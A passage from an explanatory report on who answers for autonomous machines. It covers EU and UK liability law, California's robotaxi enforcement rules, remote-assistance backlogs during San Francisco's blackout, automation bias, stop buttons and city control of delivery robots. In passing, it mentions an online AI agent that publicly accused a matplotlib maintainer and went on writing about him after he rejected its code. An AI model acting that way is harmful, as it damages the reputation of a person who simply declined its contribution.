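These judgements are about short written stories involving cars, not pavement robots, and jurors would hear days of evidence. *The Accountability Horizon* cites further experimental evidence, from Noh, that ordinary people spread responsibility across a network of humans and AI systems. If so, an investigation that names a single culprit may not match how the public sees the accident.

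### Product liability in the European Union

Nannini and colleagues list the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that providers of AI agents must follow. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, even if the manufacturer was not at fault.

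The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This would be very hard for a pedestrian who has never seen the robot's software, so the directive makes it easier. Suppose that a delivery robot first sold in 2027 breaks a woman's wrist in Lyon:

1. She gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a medical report and a witness. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets.
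2. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also does so if she shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. If the robot was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. She may get the log and still find it too technical to prove her case. If the difficulty is excessive and she can show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, the court presumes whatever she cannot prove.
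5. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption with evidence of its own.

The rule on disclosure only reaches evidence that still exists, so it is little help if the robot has already overwritten its video.

The directive addresses some of Matthias's worries. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later if the defect came from a software update it controlled. The parents of the child hit by the galloping pet would therefore have a reasonable claim, even though nobody programmed the pet to gallop.

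One of the defences leaves a version of the gap. Unless national law excludes this defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Companies may try to use it when neural networks behave strangely. That should be difficult, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the company knew, and engineers have known for years that neural networks make strange mistakes.

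The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation, so the matplotlib maintainer could not have used it to answer the agent's accusations. It also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. The directive is mainly about manufacturers, so a claim that a delivery company carelessly used a robot that wasn't defective would depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people bring such fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

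### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for a self-driving vehicle before any accident happens. To get a vehicle authorised, a company must agree to be responsible for how the vehicle drives, which makes it the "authorised self-driving entity". If nobody in the vehicle could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys.

Someone sitting in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". This person cannot be convicted of an offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as running a red light, but must still insure the car and take over if it gives them a proper warning. The immunity protects them from becoming a moral crumple zone in most cases, although there will be arguments about whether a warning came early enough.

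The Act resembles Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque, except that a company accepts the responsibility and the state sets the terms. The safety principles used to authorise vehicles must aim to make them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can fine a company that breaks its obligations, order it to act, or withdraw its authorisation. A company also commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Such a rule might have helped California's regulators when they investigated the Cruise collision.

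Compensation is handled separately. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to identify the software fault. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

### California's notices of noncompliance

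In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light has no driver to fine, but can send the manufacturer a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the automated system was driving.

Officers have had this power only since 1 July 2026. The California State Assembly's briefing gives the date as 1 January, but the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752* delayed the power until the Department of Motor Vehicles had issued regulations on the notices. The department adopted them on 28 April, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and the text from California DMV allows notices "commencing July 1, 2026".

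As the briefing says, police do not have to send the California DMV a copy of a notice, but only when they stop the car. If an officer issues a notice any other way, for instance after watching a car drive through a junction, the DMV's regulation requires the officer to send copies to both the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours. A manufacturer would find it much harder to hide those notices.

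Neither the statute nor the regulation specifies a penalty for a notice, such as a fine or the loss of a company's permit after a set number of notices. A human driver who gets a ticket, by contrast, pays a fine and may eventually lose their licence. The California Legislature also specified that a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and manufacturers may contest the notice.

Notices may still have consequences. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026) in May, the department promised to investigate after each notice and decide what the manufacturer had to fix. If the manufacturer couldn't fix the problem, the department might restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns of the same sanctions for a manufacturer that fails to pass a notice on in time. A permit is worth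 far more to a robotaxi company than any traffic fine, so the threat is serious if the department is willing to carry it out. But the department decides case by case, so a company cannot know in advance how many red-light violations would lead to sanctions.

A police officer has to observe a violation to issue a notice, so reporting one to the police may not lead to a notice. A pedestrian who has jumped out of a driverless car's way can instead report the incident to the California DMV. Under the DMV's regulation, a credible report from the public is enough for the department to demand an explanation from the manufacturer, including video, the software version and the factors that contributed to the incident. The manufacturer must answer, but the regulation gives the pedestrian no right to see the answer.

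## Who can stop or redirect a machine while it is operating?

Clearing a driverless car that is blocking a street requires an override, which is a means of stopping, moving or redirecting a machine against its current plan. A report to the California DMV does not move the car. Several people may have an override, but the person standing next to the machine usually has the weakest one.

| Who acts | How | What they must know first | How long it takes |
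|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Pushes the machine, blocks its way or presses an emergency button, if it has one | Whether it is safe to touch and what it will do next | Seconds, if it works at all |
| Police officer or firefighter | Takes manual control, or tells the operator what to do | How to approach the car, whether its software is driving and how to switch it off | Up to 30 seconds to reach the operator in California; no limit for moving the car |
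| Remote assistant | Answers the machine's question, gives it a new goal or stops it | What is around the machine | Usually moments, plus any wait in a queue |
| Operator or emergency official | Orders a whole fleet to stop or leave an area | Where the emergency is and which roads it affects | Two minutes to direct the cars in California; longer for them to leave |

A bystander can push or lift a small robot. A woman in Pittsburgh took about a minute to lift a Kiwibot out of the verge, and she spent most of that time working out what was wrong. Nobody can move a two-tonne car this way, so a bystander has to find something that will make its software stop it.

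Police and firefighters can move a driverless car, but they need instructions. The California State Assembly briefing lists what manufacturers must now explain to them, including how to approach the car safely, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect its power and remove it from the road. A crew trained on one company's cars may still have to look up the instructions for another company's.

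A remote assistant advises a machine or gives it new goals from elsewhere, without driving it. A remote driver steers or brakes it in real time. Waymo uses assistants, and only a US-based team for crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies.

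An order to the whole fleet works best before the trouble starts. Riders lose their taxis, but cars in a depot can't block fire engines. On 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet as heavy rain approached the Bay Area, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that one of its cars still blocked a flooded junction. Five days later, with more storms coming, the company stopped all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. The mayor welcomed the decision, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026).

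### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. But when the software's assessment is uncertain, it may send a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits at the junction for the answer.

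| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars are coping |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own sites are losing power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
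| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Waymo (2026) gave most of these times in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission. The messages come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The commission's definition covers any stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those 11 hours, an average of nearly two stops per car, so the San Francisco County Transportation Authority and Local News Matters were wrong to report the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

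The figure only roughly measures the disruption. Waymo points out that it includes some ordinary delays, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, but it also counts a car that waited an hour the same as one that waited two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, though some of those cars were already parked out of the way.

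The Transportation Authority's account of the hearing describes an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes and cars that blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. At another scene, a firefighter had to leave the crew to deal with a Waymo that had entered an area it was supposed to avoid, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

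Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Lurie could text the chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, but he still waited more than an hour to learn that the cars he had reported were out of the way. Mawakana answered his first messages with a thumbs-up. At 8:24 p.m. she explained that her teams had cleared the locations before 7 p.m. and had said they would tell him.

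Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the blackout, attributed the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals. That is probably a fair account of the general traffic, but it does not explain what happened with the hotline. At the hearing, the company took responsibility for the communication failures, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, admitting that it had not performed well.

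### Why remote help ran out

A taxi firm with 829 human drivers has 829 people to deal with junctions where the traffic lights have lost power. When Waymo published *Advice, not control* (2026) in February, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A ratio like this can work because cars rarely need help at the same moment, but in a blackout many cars can need it at once.

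Suppose ten assistants each take a minute to answer a request. On an ordinary day, five requests arrive every minute, and hardly any car waits. Then the power fails, and 20 requests arrive every minute. The queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait 30 minutes. If requests then drop back to five a minute, the assistants will need another hour to clear the queue.

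Real queues can be worse than this because waiting cars can block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed this among robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. An assistant might answer one car's request correctly, but the car still can't move until a colleague frees the one in front. Smith also suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

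Smith said he was speculating, but Waymo later confirmed a backlog. It also told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had delayed answers on the emergency hotline, which should have let dispatchers bypass the queue.

Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there treat dark signals as part of the blackout and send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert. Reducing requests is more promising than hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year, but these measures help only with problems the company has foreseen. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco, after a fireworks display. Some lost power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded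 in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure. A backup centre would help if the main one lost its power or connection, but not if the city's wireless network failed, because then nobody could reach the cars.

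### What California changed

California already had a law on this subject when the lights went out. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), known as AB 1777, became law in September 2024. It required an emergency telephone line and allowed officials to move driverless cars or order them out of an area. The DMV's rules of April 2026 added deadlines, and the one for answering calls took effect on 1 July. If a driverless car now blocks a fire crew, the response should go like this:

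1. A dispatcher rings the emergency line, or a firefighter speaks to the operator through a voice link at the car. Someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds.
2. The remote worker must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow the crew's instructions.
3. If the car still doesn't move, a firefighter can use its manual override. The remote worker must be able to explain how.
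4. An official can send the company an electronic message that closes the area to its cars. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving it, and no more of its cars may enter.

The rules require companies to give responders access to override systems, but the California State Assembly describes some of the related duties as applying only to cars "equipped with" such a system. Responders may therefore encounter a car that has no manual override.

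A 53-minute wait on the hotline would now clearly break the rules, but neither the briefing nor the California DMV's announcement sets a deadline for moving the car after the company answers. According to the DMV, cars inside a closed area must leave it, and a breach could lead to restrictions on the company's permit. But the two-minute rule also covers only the time the company takes to send the instruction, so a car blocked by traffic could receive it immediately and still be there an hour later.

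Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, complained on behalf of California's cities that even under the new rules, companies have no legal duty to send anyone to the scene. The cities were supporting a bill, SB 1246, which has since become law. From 2028, local authorities will be able to penalise a company whose car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in October in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The maximum fine is $10,000, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

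The ambulance that lost 40 minutes in the blackout would have met this threshold, but one that lost 29 would not, though half an hour is a very long time for someone having a heart attack. The fine is also small for a company that provides 400,000 rides a week. The duty to have technicians near the scene may do more good. A mid-2026 version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, would have required companies to dispatch them immediately after a crash or a request from an emergency official. It would also have required enough communications capacity for the largest possible number of simultaneous remote sessions, which addresses the cause of the December queue more directly than a fine does.

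Little public evidence shows how well companies have complied since July. The fireworks jam came three days after the new telephone rule began, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reported that Lurie had contacted the state about it. The November floods stranded more cars. Fleets still get stuck, but a stranded car does not in itself break the rules. To judge compliance, the public would need to know when officials called, when somebody answered and when the car moved. Companies must file immobilisation reports, which give the length of each stop but not how long a dispatcher waited on the telephone.

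### Do human overseers notice mistakes in time?

Remote assistants mostly wait for a car to request help, and with 43 cars each they could hardly watch every trip. They can therefore help only when the software detects a possible problem. If the software confidently misclassifies a person as a shadow, for example, it will not send a request.

Even when a car requests human help, it may get the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that there was no crash and that six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus. One of them passed before the assistant answered, which may have made the mistake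 more likely.

The companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In his report, Markey reasonably uses the school bus incident to question this. A car asks for help when its software is uncertain, which is when it has the least basis for rejecting the answer. Markey is less convincing when he uses the incident to question whether the assistant held a US driving licence. That concern applies mainly to Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who make up half of the total, and the assistant in this incident was in the Detroit suburbs.

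All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo's quarterly count of stops in California has since provided some of this information, but nobody outside the company can tell how often the staff were wrong. They could have given a thousand bad answers in more than 160,000 stops, or only one, which would be an excellent record.

Remote staff can also help after an accident. When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The car had stopped almost immediately by itself, so the assistant had time to think.

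Signal delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a stopped car waiting for advice. In San Francisco, cars stood for minutes because nobody was free to answer.

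Experiments on other kinds of oversight suggest that people tend not to correct a system that is usually right, even when they have the evidence to reject its output. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

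People can also see a hazard and fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it met an obstacle it would not avoid. Twenty-one of them, or 28%, crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle. They apparently expected the car to avoid it.

Neither experiment tested remote assistants. An assistant with a stationary car and one clear question has more time than a driver heading for an obstacle. But the assistant sees the street only through the car's sensors, and on a bad day hundreds of other cars may be waiting. A company could easily measure how these conditions affect accuracy by sending its assistants recorded scenes with known answers during quiet and busy shifts, then publish the results.

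### Oversight under European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them. The Machinery Regulation, a separate EU law, covers supervision of autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can run without an operator's constant involvement. Cars approved for the road come under vehicle law instead.

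| | AI Act, Article 14 | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer must be able to do | Understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely | Follow the machine's movements from a distance, and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position |
| Protection against inattention | The design must help overseers stay aware of automation bias | The machine must alert the supervisor to dangers that need action |
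| Stop control | A stop button or similar procedure for the overseer | An emergency stop on the machine, unless it would not reduce the risk |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 20 January 2027 |

The Machinery Regulation is the more useful of the two for a delivery robot, because its duties are concrete and begin sooner. It is good that Article 14 mentions automation bias, but awareness is probably a weak remedy. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

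Neither law sets a maximum number of machines for each supervisor or a time limit for responding. A company could therefore give a supervisor excellent screens and a reliable stop command but make that person responsible for 43 robots. California sets a time limit for answering an emergency call, but it also lets companies decide how many cars each assistant looks after.

### Should bystanders have a stop button?

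In 2023, activists stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. The method took seconds and required no knowledge of the software, but the stopped cars obstructed the street, which was the problem the activists were protesting.

A proper stop button could prevent some injuries, because a person at the scene may see something that the software has missed and a remote assistant doesn't know about. Anyone who had seen the woman under the Cruise car and pressed such a button before the car moved again could have kept it from dragging her. A call to the company would almost certainly have taken too long, even with a 30-second limit.

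The objections mostly concern people who would press the button for other reasons. Protesters or bored teenagers could halt one car after another. A thief could stop a delivery robot to make it easier to break into or carry off. Stopping a car could also endanger a passenger by leaving them within reach of anyone outside. Barmann's report from July describes vandals attacking a Waymo while a passenger sat helpless inside. Driverless cars also sometimes stop in places where they must not stay, such as railway tracks.

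But anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. Leaving out a stop button therefore prevents less mischief than it seems to, and it denies people who are trying to help a quick, safe way to stop the car. The main difference is that a button would let someone stop the car and leave, without having to stay in front of it. A time limit would remove most of that difference. The button might hold the car for 20 seconds and connect the person to the operator, who could extend the stop or cancel it.

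A public stop control still seems unsuitable for moving cars with passengers. Somebody would have to get dangerously close to press it, and a sudden stop could cause a collision from behind. A better version would work only when the car was moving at walking pace or stationary, as the Cruise car was before it set off again, and would let the passenger ask the operator to override the stop.

A stop button is easier to justify on pavement robots because they are slow, carry no passengers, and can stop almost anywhere without endangering anyone. It would probably cause some late meals and some theft. Given the Pittsburgh trial, operators should also expect some abuse of the button, though from people who were already kicking the robots.

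A stop button would not help everyone. A wheelchair user who meets a robot on a narrow pavement needs it to back away, because if it only stopped, it would still block her way. She would be better off with a control that made the robot reverse to the last wide place, or released its wheels so that a companion could push it aside. She would also need to be able to reach the control from her chair. A blind pedestrian would need a way to find it, perhaps by speaking to the robot. Engineers who think only about emergency stops could easily overlook both people's needs.

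Bystanders can sometimes block an online agent's access to a service or project without being able to stop the agent itself. The shop in the parcel example could cancel the assistant's token, and the assistant would lose access to the woman's orders but continue working on other websites. Shambaugh could reject the code that the agent offered to matplotlib, but he could not make it stop writing about him. Whoever was running the agent could do that, as could the companies whose services it used.

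## Who decides whether the machines may operate in a place?

A stop button helps someone who is already facing a machine, but a council or state regulator can act earlier by deciding whether machines may use a street, how many may use it and on what terms. This control is too slow to free a wheelchair user stuck behind a stalled robot, though it can keep robots off pavements that are too narrow for both. Officials can also ask what the machines are for before they grant a permit, when the company has a reason to answer.

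| Instrument | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot permit | Allows the machines for a limited time while officials study them | Delivery robots in Chicago, until May 2027 |
| Fleet cap | Limits the number of machines | Glendale, 30 robots for each of two operators |
| Excluded streets | Keeps machines out of certain places | San Francisco, which limits delivery robots to less busy areas |
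| Insurance and data conditions | Make sure the operator can pay for harm, and limit what its machines record | Hoboken, New Jersey, where pavement-survey robots may not store personal information |
| Operating restriction | Withdraws part of a company's permission | Waymo on California's freeways |
| Suspension or revocation | Withdraws all of it | Cruise in California |
| Ban | Applies to every operator | Delivery robots on Toronto's pavements |

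Without such conditions, people may not know what a company has to do when something goes wrong. In October 2025 an Uber Eats robot collided with a cyclist in a bike lane in Jersey City, who suffered concussion and a broken collarbone. According to NJDOT BPRC (2026), New Jersey's resource centre for walking and cycling, the robot appeared to leave the scene immediately, until a bystander stopped it. The centre says it is unclear what procedures apply when a robot's safety systems fail. A permit could require the robot to stay at the scene, and the operator to contact the injured person and carry insurance.

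### Chicago's pilot

Chicago's council approved delivery robots in September 2022, with 48 votes in favour (Chicago Councilmatic, *Ordinance O2022-2365*, 2022). Operators would need a permit and could run the robots only in the zones it specified. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* described a small-scale trial to find out whether robots could work safely "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

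The city said that these permits lasted two years and could not be renewed. But in 2025 a council committee considered renewing Coco's permit, as McDevitt reported in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, so the limit was less strict than the city had said.

Coco Robotics started work in two districts in December 2024, more than two years after the vote. Serve Robotics followed in September 2025, in 14 neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By the time most residents had encountered a robot and formed an opinion, the council had already voted and the mayor who proposed the pilot had left office.

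Josh Robertson (John Roberts in MyJoyOnline's account), whose family had to dodge a robot on a walk, started a petition asking the city to pause the pilot until it had published its findings on safety and disabled access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. Axios counted more than 2,350 signatures in December 2025, and WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) reported about 3,700 in March. By October 2026 there were over 4,600, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. The petition was growing much more slowly by then. Fewer than one in 500 Chicagoans had signed it, though many residents lived where no robot had yet gone.

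The companies' most direct setback came in the 1st Ward, one of 50 districts that each elect an alderman to the council. Coco and Serve wanted to cover the whole ward, which includes parts of Wicker Park and Logan Square. Alderman Daniel La Spata held a public meeting with both companies, and then his office circulated an online survey. Futurism reports roughly 500 responses, nearly 83% of them in strong disagreement with the expansion. La Spata refused the expansion but let Coco keep the area it already served on the ward's eastern side.

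The survey shows that some 400 people objected strongly to the robots, but not that 83% of the ward opposed them. Respondents chose to take part, and people who are angry about the robots are more likely to fill in a form than people who have barely noticed them. A Chicago ward has about 55,000 residents, so around 1% of them responded. Supporters could also have responded, and very few seem to have done so, which is weak evidence that the robots had few enthusiasts there.

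An alderman can decide whether the robots may operate in a ward because the council helps oversee the permits. Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026) explains that a ward-level hold can limit the robots in one area while the citywide pilot continues. This gives residents an official they can reach, but it also means that robots may operate on one side of a ward boundary while residents on the other side are surveyed.

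In March 2026 a robot crashed into a bus shelter, as CBS News reported in *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). On 31 August a runner filmed Coco robots crowding a pavement. Coco apologised and blamed a "deployment error" that had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). In October two customers sued Coco and Serve over the data their robots collect.

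Despite this, the pilot grew in December, when Serve expanded into three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents. The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council extends it. City officials told WBEZ Chicago that they review monthly reports from both companies. Those reports may contain some of the evidence that the petitioners want published and that the council will need before it votes.

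### Toronto, San Francisco and Glendale

Toronto has prohibited delivery robots on its pavements since 2021, and San Francisco confines them to less busy parts of the city. Toronto's rule is easy for pedestrians to understand and for officers to enforce, since any robot on the pavement is breaking it. However, the ban prevents the city from learning on its own streets whether better robots would cause fewer problems. San Francisco's approach should reduce awkward encounters, but some quiet streets are narrow, and a pedestrian with a wheelchair or a pram may still be unable to get past a robot.

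Glendale began with no arrangement for the robots, and its councillors did not at first know whose they were. One councillor, Ardy Kassakhian, complained that nobody had asked the city's permission. He told MyJoyOnline that he had seen a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person. He wanted operating rules, insurance, accessibility standards and limits in crowded areas.

The council considered a temporary ban but later chose a one-year pilot with two operators, which must sign agreements with the city before they start. Kassakhian, by then mayor, voted against the pilot, according to Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*. Another councillor, Elen Asatryan, said she loved the robots but wanted the companies to deal with broken-down ones faster.

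Glendale's cap of 60 robots would still allow the city, which has under 200,000 people, about eight times as many robots per resident as Chicago, which reportedly has roughly 100. The cancellation clause is the stronger protection, because it lets the city end an agreement "for convenience" with 30 days' notice. The council could cancel because the robots were too much trouble, without having to prove that one was dangerous, so an operator has good reason to answer complaints.

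### When the decision belongs to someone else

A city can use these powers only if a higher government has left them to it. If a state or national law reserves a subject for that government, a conflicting local rule has no effect, which lawyers call pre-emption. For example, a state law that permitted delivery robots on every pavement could override a city's ban. Kassakhian said that uncertainty over who had authority was one of Glendale's concerns.

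In California, state agencies decide whether robotaxis may operate in a place. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether and where driverless cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission separately regulates taxi services that use them. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) notes that the department's new rules left the commission's requirements unchanged. In November 2025 the department expanded Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). That area includes many cities whose councils had no vote on the decision.

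San Francisco could not make the decision itself, so in January 2023 its transportation authority asked the commission to deny Waymo permission to run a commercial service throughout the city. The authority's letter described cars blocking traffic, often on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes occur. That August the commission allowed Waymo's rival Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, according to the California State Assembly, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at junctions.

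State Senator Dave Cortese, who represents much of Santa Clara County, has objected to this lack of local control. Cities that want robotaxis also lack this control. Baron mentions in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that San Jose's mayor had to urge the regulators to allow the service there.

There is a decent case for letting states decide whether driverless taxis may operate. A taxi may cross four cities in one trip, and few councils can afford engineers who understand its software. But the local fire brigade has to deal with a taxi that stops in front of a hydrant. California has given local officials some power over driverless cars that get in the way of emergency crews, but a city there still can't refuse the service.

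National governments largely decide whether drones may operate in a place. A resident of Phoenix who objects to the noise of Zipline's planned flights would have to persuade the Federal Aviation Administration in Washington.

### California's order against Waymo

In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles was worried about Cruise but did not want to shut the company down. At the time it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Halving the fleet roughly halved its exposure to every kind of accident but did not repair the software. Less than two months later, one of the remaining cars dragged a pedestrian along the road.

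The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can now choose a restriction that fits the fault. It can limit the speed of a company's cars, restrict them to certain hours, areas, types of road or weather conditions, or require a test driver in the car. The company can ask the department to lift the restriction by submitting data that show how the company has dealt with the problem. New entrants must earn permission in stages. According to the DMV, the maker of an ordinary-sized car must complete 50,000 miles of tests with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle and the way the company runs it are safe.

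Waymo's freeway service became a prominent test of this approach.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo begins driverless freeway rides |
| 18 May 2026 | Its cars enter freeway construction zones; Waymo suspends freeway rides that month |
| June | It recalls nearly 3,900 cars to correct the software |
| July | Freeway rides resume |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame |
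| 6 November | A car tries to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The department bars Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state |
| 17 November | The order becomes public |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action to address the May incidents.

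Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It nevertheless suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets and said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Its taxis still run on ordinary streets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing the freeways could change the length and price of many trips, so the restriction puts commercial pressure on the company.

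One of the new recalls concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Waymo finished the update for police-directed junctions on 6 November but was still working on the freeway fix two weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that both recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles.

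The order will stay in force until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This seems a sensible use of the new powers, because it covers the roads where the fault appeared without taking taxis away from everyone in San Francisco. But the software had seemed adequate in July, so another assurance from the company should not be enough to lift the order. A long series of supervised trips through real roadworks, with published results, would be much more convincing.

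The department could also have told the public sooner. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says the order became public only when a newspaper reported it, six days after its date. Road workers at other sites would presumably have wanted to know about the order on the day it was dated.

### What operators and residents can prove

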